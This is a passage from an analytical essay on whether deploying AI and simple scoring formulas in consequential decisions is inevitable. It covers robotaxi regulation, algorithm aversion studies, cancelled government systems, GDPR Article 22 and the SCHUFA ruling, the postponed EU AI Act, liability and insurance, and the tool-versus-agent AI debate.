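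Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers. According to the company's own figures, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in this comparison, but the regulator's data also show improvement. Hubbard found 6 collisions of any kind per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures.

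California restricted Waymo despite its good average safety record. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from all freeways on 11 November, although Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The ban did not cover ordinary streets. Waymo then restricted its freeway service in other states too.

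The ban was the second interruption to Waymo's freeway service in 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo had withdrawn from freeways in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned at the end of July, and three months later its cars were entering construction zones again. The California DMV says it will lift the ban only after Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

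China's regulators acted more broadly, and stopped issuing new licences to the whole industry after more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stalled on the streets of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze prevented companies from enlarging their fleets or entering new cities. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that officials had begun to lift it by July, after a safety review. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. By October Baidu's service had reached 30 cities, according to 杨's article on the company's quarterly results, *百度Q3财报* (2026).

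China's government paused expansion for about three months even though the country was competing with the United States for leadership of this industry. This is good evidence that governments still have a choice when they face a rival. Rivalry may have shortened the pause, though, since licensing resumed before either Baidu or the government had publicly explained what went wrong.

### What the old regression models show

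As evidence that adoption is slow in decisions about people's lives, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the inventory in "Against Predictive Optimization". Old regression models were common in it, more complex methods were rare, and transformers, the design behind large language models, were absent. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise.

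The same passage acknowledges that these applications "have proliferated". Courts, insurers and child-welfare agencies may have been slow to adopt modern AI, but some of them adopted simple scoring formulas long ago, and the dumb-optimiser claim is about those formulas. An agency that rejects a transformer because nobody can explain its output, and buys a regression instead, has held back on modern AI but still installed a simple optimiser.

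Most of the things that slow down a driverless car have much less effect on a formula:

| | Driverless car | Formula that ranks benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Years of driving, much of it on public roads | A few hours on a computer, using past claims |
| Equipment | A fleet of specialised vehicles | Computers the office already owns |
| A typical mistake | Blocks a road in front of witnesses | Sends a letter to one household |
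| Who first bears the cost | Passengers, other road users and the company | The claimant |

Testing a tool on past claims gives a manager a number to put in a purchasing report without anyone risking a crash, although such tests are often poor, as Epic's sepsis model and the bail study's missing outcomes both illustrate. It also matters whether other people witness a failure. California restricted Waymo six days after the first November incident, whereas Michigan eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud findings against people who had never appealed.

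Safety may not be the main reason the old techniques survive. Dressel and Farid's formula used two facts about a person and did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137. If the available records contain only a little information about what a person will do, a more complex model can't predict much better, and an agency has no reason to pay for one. On this explanation, the technology reached these fields decades ago in a simple form that was good enough for the people who bought it.

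Epic's model also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument poorly. They cite its failure to show how hard complex models are to check, but the original version was a regression, a relatively simple kind of model, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

They predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control, even of simple systems, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors "to make business sense". This is plausible for Waymo, which loses customers and permission to operate when its cars drive badly. It is much less plausible for an insurer that profits from wrongly denied claims, or for an agency whose mistakes are counted as savings.

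### Replies to the essay

*Lab vs. Life* suggests two ways in which AI could spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. First, a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas factories had to rebuild themselves around electric motors. Second, even if most organisations hesitate, start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules (as Uber did with taxi laws) might adopt AI early and out-compete everyone who waited.

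So far, the driverless-taxi industry gives only partial support to the second suggestion. Federal regulators opened an investigation the day after Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The newspaper still described Waymo as the industry's clear leader, and Waymo expands in steps that include closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Boldness is likely to work better in industries where regulators can't see mistakes so easily.

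*Lab vs. Life* reduces the disagreement to a prediction that AI won't quickly become so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies, and a choice by people not to remove humans from decisions or neglect other safety measures. Simple optimisers can do harm without great intelligence, so only the choice matters much for them. Some organisations, such as Michigan's unemployment agency, have already chosen badly.

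*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". It concedes that they may be completely right about the pace of diffusion, and its main concern is whether AI could eventually replace human thought and labour. The objection has some force on that question. But whether organisations will inevitably hand over decisions is a question about institutions, so their habits are the right evidence for answering it.

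Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some readers had taken their disappointment with GPT-5 as support for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this support because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly. Their core claim, they wrote, is that many steps separate a new ability from its effect on society, and that people can intervene at each one. They described their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and applied it to similar technologies that nobody calls AI.

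This version is much more useful against the claim of inevitability because it holds even if simple systems spread quickly. It requires only that someone could have decided otherwise at each step, as HMRC did when it stopped opening child-benefit cases. But it is less reassuring, since people can have many chances to intervene and use none of them.

Their guide gives air traffic control as an example of harmful slowness. It still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the failure to modernise clearly does great harm. Slowness may also keep a bad system in use for years. Many of Epic's customers, for example, were slow to replace its original sepsis model.

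### What adoption surveys count

To argue that adoption is also slow outside dangerous work, Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on an August 2024 survey, which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI (systems that produce text or images). Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent of adults after three years, but they cost far more, and the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using either technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and that they spread within years. It adds that a survey of adults leaves out AI that companies build into their own software.

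Adoption has risen since then. The share of American firms using AI in the Census Bureau's business survey grew from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Companies are evidently willing to expand their use of AI before they can measure a benefit. Deployment pressure would produce this result, but so would ordinary optimism.

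Neither survey is a good measure of how far simple optimisers have spread, because both ask about AI. Suppose that 60 of 100 insurers set premiums with a regression they installed in 2005, and 20 use a chatbot to draft emails. If managers think of only the chatbot as AI, the reported adoption rate will be 20 per cent, even though a formula affects what customers pay at 60 of the insurers. Surveys of businesses also leave out courts and welfare offices. And a firm that answers yes may use AI to summarise meetings or to reject loan applications, and the second use gives AI much more authority.

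A survey designed for this question would avoid the word "AI". It would ask whether any score or formula affects decisions about individuals, whether the result takes effect automatically, and how often staff overturn it.

### Whether people resist algorithms

People's distrust of machines could also slow adoption. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, using facts from their applications. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a person, usually themselves. Before choosing, some of them saw the model's forecasts and how accurate they were. This made them less likely to choose the model, even when they had seen it outperform the person. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily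 than a machine's.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

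Participants moved their estimates further toward advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from other people. But national-security professionals who made forecasts for a living moved their estimates toward the algorithm's advice less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and in the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's results also tended to choose it. Seeing errors therefore seems to cause much of the aversion. This is troubling because the errors were hard to see in many of the worst cases. For example, a clerk who never learns that flagged claimants were honest has no reason to lose confidence in the program.

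People's willingness to rely on AI also depends on the decision. Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) combined the results of earlier studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the decision needs to take their particular circumstances into account. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a person. This fits with many people being willing to let a computer detect card fraud but not choose their medical treatment. It also suggests that claimants with unusual circumstances would resist an automated benefit decision, but a welfare office doesn't usually give them a choice. Officials buy these programs to score other people, whom they may never meet.

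Staff can obstruct a program more effectively than claimants can, but their resistance may be easy to overcome. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust an imperfect model's forecasts. These participants were much more willing to use the model, even when they could change each forecast only slightly. An office could use this finding to persuade good clerks to accept a program more accurate than they are. It could also make clerks more comfortable with a program by letting them move a fraud score by two points out of a hundred, which would be too little to correct a serious mistake.

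## Law, liability and the withdrawal of failed systems

Courts, city councils and ministers can stop a bad program, even when the clerk using it can only move a score by two points. Governments have withdrawn dozens of automated systems, and some legislatures restrict what organisations may automate. The law also determines who pays for a wrong decision, which affects how much an organisation will spend to avoid one.

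### The 61 cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, was the first broad survey of automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled. It covered Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The lab asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly during 2020. It found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America and 10 in the United Kingdom. It then studied 12 in depth and interviewed 23 people.

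| When the government stopped the system | Number |
|---|---|
| During development | 3 |
| After a pilot | 9 |
| After use had begun | 31 |
| By a ban or moratorium in advance | 18 |

About half of the systems therefore never got past a trial. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a crime-prediction program for four years, commissioned an independent review and dropped it. After critics objected, a New Zealand minister rejected a plan to score children's risk of abuse. The 18 advance bans are less impressive than they look, because many concerned police use of facial recognition, and some of the police forces covered may have already tried it. Matching faces is also a different task from ranking benefit claims.

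Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so most systems have more than one:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |

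The 31 systems whose effectiveness officials doubted are a different group from the 31 stopped after use had begun. Of the 19 cases counted as "legal action", nine were bans that city councils passed, usually after years of campaigning. The other ten were legal challenges, and eight of them succeeded. Judges or regulators found, for example, that a system for assessing teachers in Houston denied them due process, and that a Dutch fraud-detection system called SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

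The survey did not count the systems that stayed in use, so the share cancelled could be anything from half, if these governments had 122 automated systems, to 1 per cent, if they had 6,100. Few governments published registers in 2020, so nobody could say which was closer. Searching news reports also mostly finds systems that journalists wrote about, and rarely finds useless programs that an office quietly switched off, so the 24 media investigations probably overstate how often the press is responsible for a cancellation.

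Half of the systems, 31 in all, were already making or influencing decisions when governments stopped them. Of these, 17 had attracted critical media coverage and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. Redden and colleagues therefore argued that agencies should have to prove that a system works and is lawful before they use it, and to list it in a public register. A register would also show how many systems agencies use in total.

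### Later counts, and systems that came back

Two later studies counted abandoned systems in different ways. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems that critics had campaigned against, including chatbots and other commercial products. Organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using 16. These figures don't show how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted a product as abandoned if even one of its buyers had dropped it.

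Most of the 24 systems ended because their owners decided to stop them. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than tools that governments used on people who might not know the tools existed, and cases that ended in court took years. Publicity could make withdrawal much faster. Oregon's human services department had piloted a tool for predicting child maltreatment for four years, and halted it two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the risks of a similar tool and Oregon's own use of such scoring.

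Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 (just over 4 per cent) in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Of those 91 systems, 77 were already in use. Unlike the Cardiff survey, the study has a total to measure against, but that total covers only incidents and controversies, so it leaves out systems that worked and systems that nobody complained about.

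Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 respondents described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that they thought their organisation should have abandoned. The reasons were very different from those in the incident database:

| Factor | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

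Fourteen of the 17 survey cases involved technical difficulties, such as poor data or poor model performance, and only one involved legal concerns. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that public records exaggerate the role of ethics and law, because projects that fail for mundane technical reasons don't make the news. In Britain, for example, Tech Monitor reported that the government had dropped six AI prototypes for its welfare system after problems with reliability, testing and expansion, which emerged only because The Guardian filed freedom-of-information requests. This counts against inevitability, since cost and poor performance can end a project before it leads to a court case.

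Some withdrawn systems return. Chappidi and Singh excluded many systems from their count because the owners had only suspended them in one place or reintroduced them with a change. HireVue, for instance, removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the software. A supplier that loses its contract with one city can also still sell the same product to others. Johnson and colleagues followed PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. Its maker renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the program. Public records showed contracts with dozens of American cities, and in 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's technology.

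A withdrawn system can return to use without any failure of oversight. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own patients' data before reinstalling it has done what critics asked. The return is a problem if the new version still has the old fault, and a buyer in another city may have no way of knowing that it does.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by learned models. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the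 contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

European data protection authorities issued guidance to stop organisations from getting round the word "solely" with a nominal reviewer. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. A Cigna doctor signing denials in batches would probably fail that test if he worked in Europe, but no one could enforce the requirement until someone found out how long he spent on each file.

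Splitting scoring and deciding between two companies creates another gap. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank made the decisions. The bank could have replied that it employed a person to decide, and that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

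The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. Suppose a bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants whose score is below a cutoff. The score has largely decided the outcome, so the agency has to meet the conditions of Article 22. If the bank rejects 55 of them and can show what else it considered, it is less clear whether the agency has to meet those conditions. The court set no percentage, so other courts will have to decide how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply.

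The ruling matters for simple optimisers because its test is how much authority a score has in practice, not who signs the letter. But its remedies depend on people complaining, and a claimant who doesn't know that a program scored her can't ask for a person to review the decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would also have made clear that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states' first compromise draft had left this change out by spring.

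The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' common position on the package in October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies. Other parts of the package could make bad systems harder to find. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used one of these, the right to request their own data, to defend their rights at work.

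### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because its duties apply even when a person makes the final decision. It classes systems as high-risk if organisations use them for certain purposes, such as hiring, assessing creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. They must also help the people overseeing the systems stay aware of automation bias. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

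These duties address untrained reviewers more directly than a rule against solely automated decisions does. But they set no definite limit on how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour, so an office could train its staff well and still give them six seconds per file.

The act also leaves out some of the systems that have done the most harm. It covers software that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so income averaging in Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it. It is also unclear whether the act covers old statistical formulas. Commission guidelines from 2025 mention linear and logistic regression in a passage about long-established methods that the definition may not cover. A law aimed at AI can miss the simplest systems, even when they have more authority than the complicated ones.

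The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In June, the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). The stated reason was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The National Law Review reported in July that the change had entered into force. The delayed stand-alone systems include those used in education, employment and migration, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

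The extra sixteen months may have a lasting effect, because the act generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before its duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly. Public authorities must bring older systems into line by August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. A lender that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could avoid duties that would apply to the same model a month later. This rewards lenders for keeping an old model, which is often a mistake when borrowers change.

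### Britain and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there may now make significant decisions entirely by machine for a much wider range of reasons, although the old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, says the act strengthened people's rights. This is fair with regard to information, but the main change is that the law now relies less on restricting automated decisions and more on safeguards after they are made.

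Neither version has much effect on a program that refers cases to an official. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Trendall reports that over three years officials rejected around 7,000 requests the model had flagged, saving less than £5 million. The department would not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

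The department's own analysis found that the model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, although those flags were less likely to be correct. The model also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, but officials rejected the same share of flagged requests from both groups. The model may have been right about both, or officials may have tended to follow it. The department admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" but decided to retrain it instead of withdrawing it. It defends the model by saying that it is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always make the final decision.

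Outsiders know this much partly because the government told its departments in 2024 to publish records of their algorithms. The register had 125 entries by April 2026, 116 of them added since the start of 2025. The department left details out of 17 fields in its record for the fraud model, arguing that those details could help fraudsters. The concern is reasonable, but outsiders cannot appeal against the omissions as they could against a refused freedom-of-information request.

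A White House memorandum from April 2025 governs how American federal agencies use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. Like the EU's act, the memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

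Agencies also decide for themselves which of their systems are high-impact. In the government's 2025 inventory they listed 445 as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, and judged that another 110 were not, although the rules presumed they were. Some of those judgements may be right, for example if a tool in a benefits office only sorts the post. In 2023 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that only 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that then applied to them, such as preparing an inventory. Three administrations in a row have made adopting AI a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, so the officials who enforce the safeguards also answer to people who want the systems installed.

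Other countries require more. A 2016 French law requires the government to notify people affected by any algorithm that automates an administrative decision, disclose the algorithm on request and let them appeal to a person, according to Schneier in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. Canada requires a published impact assessment for systems that make administrative decisions. In *AI Use by the US Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want the United States to adopt such assessments and add public comment periods, which neither country requires.

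In September 2026 California banned employers from firing workers solely on the decision of an AI system, a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work. Whether the ban does more than prevent fully automated dismissals depends, as with Article 22 of the GDPR, on what a manager has to do before the decision counts as hers.

### How liability and insurance change the calculation

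All these rules specify what an organisation must do. Liability instead makes the organisation pay for the harm it causes and leaves it to find the cheapest way to avoid causing harm. This raises *s*, the share of the harm that the organisation bears, in the earlier inequality for when review is worthwhile.

The rise in *s*, the share of the harm that the office bears, depends on how many victims win compensation. Suppose each wrong decision costs a claimant $1,000, and 1 victim in 20 sues successfully and recovers the full amount (all figures in this part are invented). The office then pays an average of $50 per mistake, so *s* is only 5 per cent. In the earlier example, reviewing every decision paid for itself only if the office bore about 42 per cent of the harm. A court could raise *s* to that level by awarding each successful claimant about $8,300, or by making it easier for the other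 19 to claim.

Class actions let victims share the cost of suing. It makes no financial sense for one person to spend $5,000 on a lawyer to recover $1,000, but if 10,000 victims share legal costs of $1 million, each pays $100. Johnson and colleagues report that the lawyers who challenged Idaho's algorithm for allocating home care spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. At $300 an hour, the total would come to about $640,000. They won a settlement that restored people's original care budgets.

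Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the organisation was careless, so an organisation that tested its program properly may owe her nothing even when the program harms her. Under strict liability, the organisation has to pay whether or not it was careless. This gives it a reason to look for precautions that a judge would never have thought to demand, such as changing a bad proxy. It also spares the victim from proving what happened inside a program she can't examine.

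Insurance can turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly bill that managers notice. Suppose a program has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $5 million in damages. The expected loss is $100,000, and an insurer that adds 30 per cent for its costs and profit will charge $130,000. If auditing a random sample of decisions reduces the chance to 0.8 per cent, the premium falls to $52,000. The audit, which cost $2,000 in the earlier example of 400 reviews, saves the office $78,000 in premiums.

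Insurance can encourage audits only if the insurer can check that they happen. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless offices the same, and an insured office has less reason to take care than an uninsured one. Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer pay the first part of any loss. Shared software is harder to insure. If 500 offices use the same program, one fault could bring 500 claims in a month, and an insurer may refuse to cover it at any price the offices would pay. Buyers could take that refusal as a useful warning that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

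Too much liability can also do harm. Suppose clerks get 4 per cent of decisions wrong and a program gets 2 per cent wrong. If the office has to pay for the program's mistakes but not for the clerks', it may keep the clerks, even though their mistakes harm twice as many people. The same liability rule should apply to both.

### When liability fails

**Harm that is hard to trace.** Suppose 100,000 people who would have repaid a loan apply to a lender. Its staff would have wrongly rejected 5,000 of them. A faulty program rejects those 5,000 and another 1,000. Nobody is entitled to a loan, so a rejected applicant has to show that she would have received one if not for the program's fault. The chance of that is only 1 in 6, and civil courts generally require more than an even chance. All 6,000 would lose, and the lender would pay nothing for the 1,000 rejections the program added. A regulator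 with access to all the records could easily detect the increase, which is a good reason not to rely on individual lawsuits alone.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 2026. Under it, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers only death, injury and damage to property or data, so it may help a patient injured by a faulty medical program but not a family that lost its benefits. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

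Some victims of failed systems cannot sue, and others never do. Many don't know that a program was involved. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and the state paid $460,000 to settle with three of them. Johnson and colleagues note that hundreds of others suffered similar cuts and received nothing. In the cases they studied, when an organisation abandoned a system already in use, it usually didn't reconsider the system's past decisions.

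**Buyers can bear the whole cost of a failed system when suppliers should share it.** Arkansas paid the whole settlement, although interRAI had developed the algorithm. A supplier in that position can sell the same product to another state without having lost anything. Buyers can write contracts that make the supplier share the cost, but they don't always bargain well. Indiana hired IBM to automate its welfare system, and Redden and colleagues report that the contract bound the state even though the system had wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps and medical cover. Indiana and IBM sued each other.

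When the state does pay, the money comes from taxpayers. An official who approved a harmful scheme may have moved to another job by the time a court orders compensation, and the scheme's savings may have helped her get that job. Damages therefore deter a welfare agency much less than they deter a company whose owners lose the money.

Some firms are too small to pay for the harm they cause. A start-up with $2 million in assets can't lose more than $2 million, so if its program does $50 million of harm, the firm can pay for at most 4 per cent of the damage. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Governments can reduce it by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers, or by making the larger organisation that bought the program liable as well.

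### Whether pressure is winning

The cities that banned facial recognition, the eight successful legal challenges and the draft that dropped the changes to Article 22 support the view that deployment is a choice, while the postponed AI Act, Britain's looser rules and PredPol's new name support the view that pressure prevails. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the postponement through the European Parliament, told entrepreneurs and engineers that Parliament was pressing the "pause" button on the act and cutting red tape so that technology companies would stay in Europe, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект*. That is an argument about competition, whether or not the technical standards were ready.

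Legislators could have chosen not to postpone the law, so the delay doesn't show that the outcome was inevitable. They may still tend to give way under the same pressure, but the evidence is mixed. European governments at first resisted similar lobbying over Article 22, and California tightened its rules in the same year that the EU delayed its own. December 2027 will be a better test, because the standards should exist by then and a second postponement would be much harder to explain on technical grounds.

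The pessimists' best evidence is how long it takes to withdraw a harmful system. Suppose, for illustration, that governments introduce 20 such systems a year and take four years to stop each one. Eighty will be in use at any time, even though governments eventually stop them all. If they took one year, there would be 20. Buying a program can take a few months, while Robodebt lasted more than four years and the Arkansas algorithm three. Faster courts would reduce the number in use. Requiring agencies to prove that a system works before they switch it on would do so too, and would also spare people the harm done while a case is being prepared.

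## Whether general-purpose AI will replace simple optimisers

Better tools might also replace simple optimisers without any action by courts or legislators. The welfare office in the earlier example tuned its program to find recorded overpayments, and the program flagged honest people with irregular hours. A large language model told to find fraud could read a claimant's payslips and letters and conclude that she had made an honest mistake about her changing shifts. If general-purpose AI can follow the purpose of an instruction in this way, the dumb-optimiser risk will fade as offices replace their old formulas.

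This argument assumes that organisations will switch to the more capable system once it exists. Surveys showing that more firms use AI don't prove this, because a firm can buy a chatbot and still keep its scoring formula. The argument also assumes that a system that understands a purpose will serve it.

### Agents or services

The writer Gwern Branwen made the economic case for more capable systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A tool AI only gives answers, and a person decides what to do with them, whereas an agent AI acts by itself. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the tool approach in 2011, gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful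 AI could remain a tool, which would make it far safer.

Branwen replied that people mostly want results rather than advice. They want to be at their destination, and directions are only a substitute. A person who approves each action also limits how fast the process runs. If approval takes up a share *h* of the time, improving the program can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A perfect program would at most double the speed when *h* is 0.5, and raise it by about 11 per cent when *h* is 0.9. As programs get faster, people therefore account for a larger share of the delay, and removing them becomes more profitable.

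People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play together as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Branwen, by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what data to examine learns more efficiently than one that takes whatever it receives. He thought it hopeless to expect everyone to keep using linear models just because they are safe and predictable. But "Against Predictive Optimization" showed in its inventory that many organisations have kept using them for decisions about individuals. Branwen acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but added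 that "the pressure will always be there".

The economic half of Branwen's argument applies to simple systems too. A formula that ranks benefit claims is a tool if it prints a list and an agent, in Karnofsky's sense, if it stops the payments. The office saves the reviewers' wages whether the program is a regression or a large language model. His argument therefore explains why a simple optimiser might gain authority at least as well as it explains why a cleverer system might replace it.

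In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected specialised systems to remain important however capable AI became. People value AI for services such as translating a document or driving a car, and no single service needs every ability. Developers therefore build specialised parts and combine them. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, would have separate parts for vision, planning and speech. Developers can test each part separately and use independent systems to check each other's work. Drexler thought that automated research would eventually supply a service for almost any task, leaving little practical reason to build one general agent. He still expected somebody to build one unless others prevented it, because so many people want to.

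Large language models don't fit this picture well, since a single model can translate, write code and summarise a contract. But general-purpose AI could still increase the number of simple optimisers in use by making them cheaper to build. Suppose AI coding tools cut the cost of the earlier welfare program from $600,000 to $60,000 (both figures are invented). At a saving of $20 per decision, an office with 3,000 claims a year would recover its money in one year instead of ten.

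Drexler agreed with Branwen that speed would push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But he expected senior officials to keep authority over strategic decisions, because they have time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. This is plausible, but it would do little to protect welfare claimants, because the head of an agency can keep full control of its strategy while a program decides every claim.

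### Small models for routine work

Much of the recent evidence on whether cheap, specialised systems can compete with general-purpose ones comes from AI agents. An agent may call a language model dozens of times to finish one job, and many of the calls are routine, such as putting a request into a fixed format. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that small models should handle most of this work. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

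In their method for switching, a company starts with an agent that runs on a large model. It records the agent's requests, removes personal data and groups similar requests. It then trains a small model on each group, which takes roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a new processor for language models and so has a stake in the question, cites their estimate that small models could replace large ones for 40 to 70 per cent of the calls in three open agent systems.

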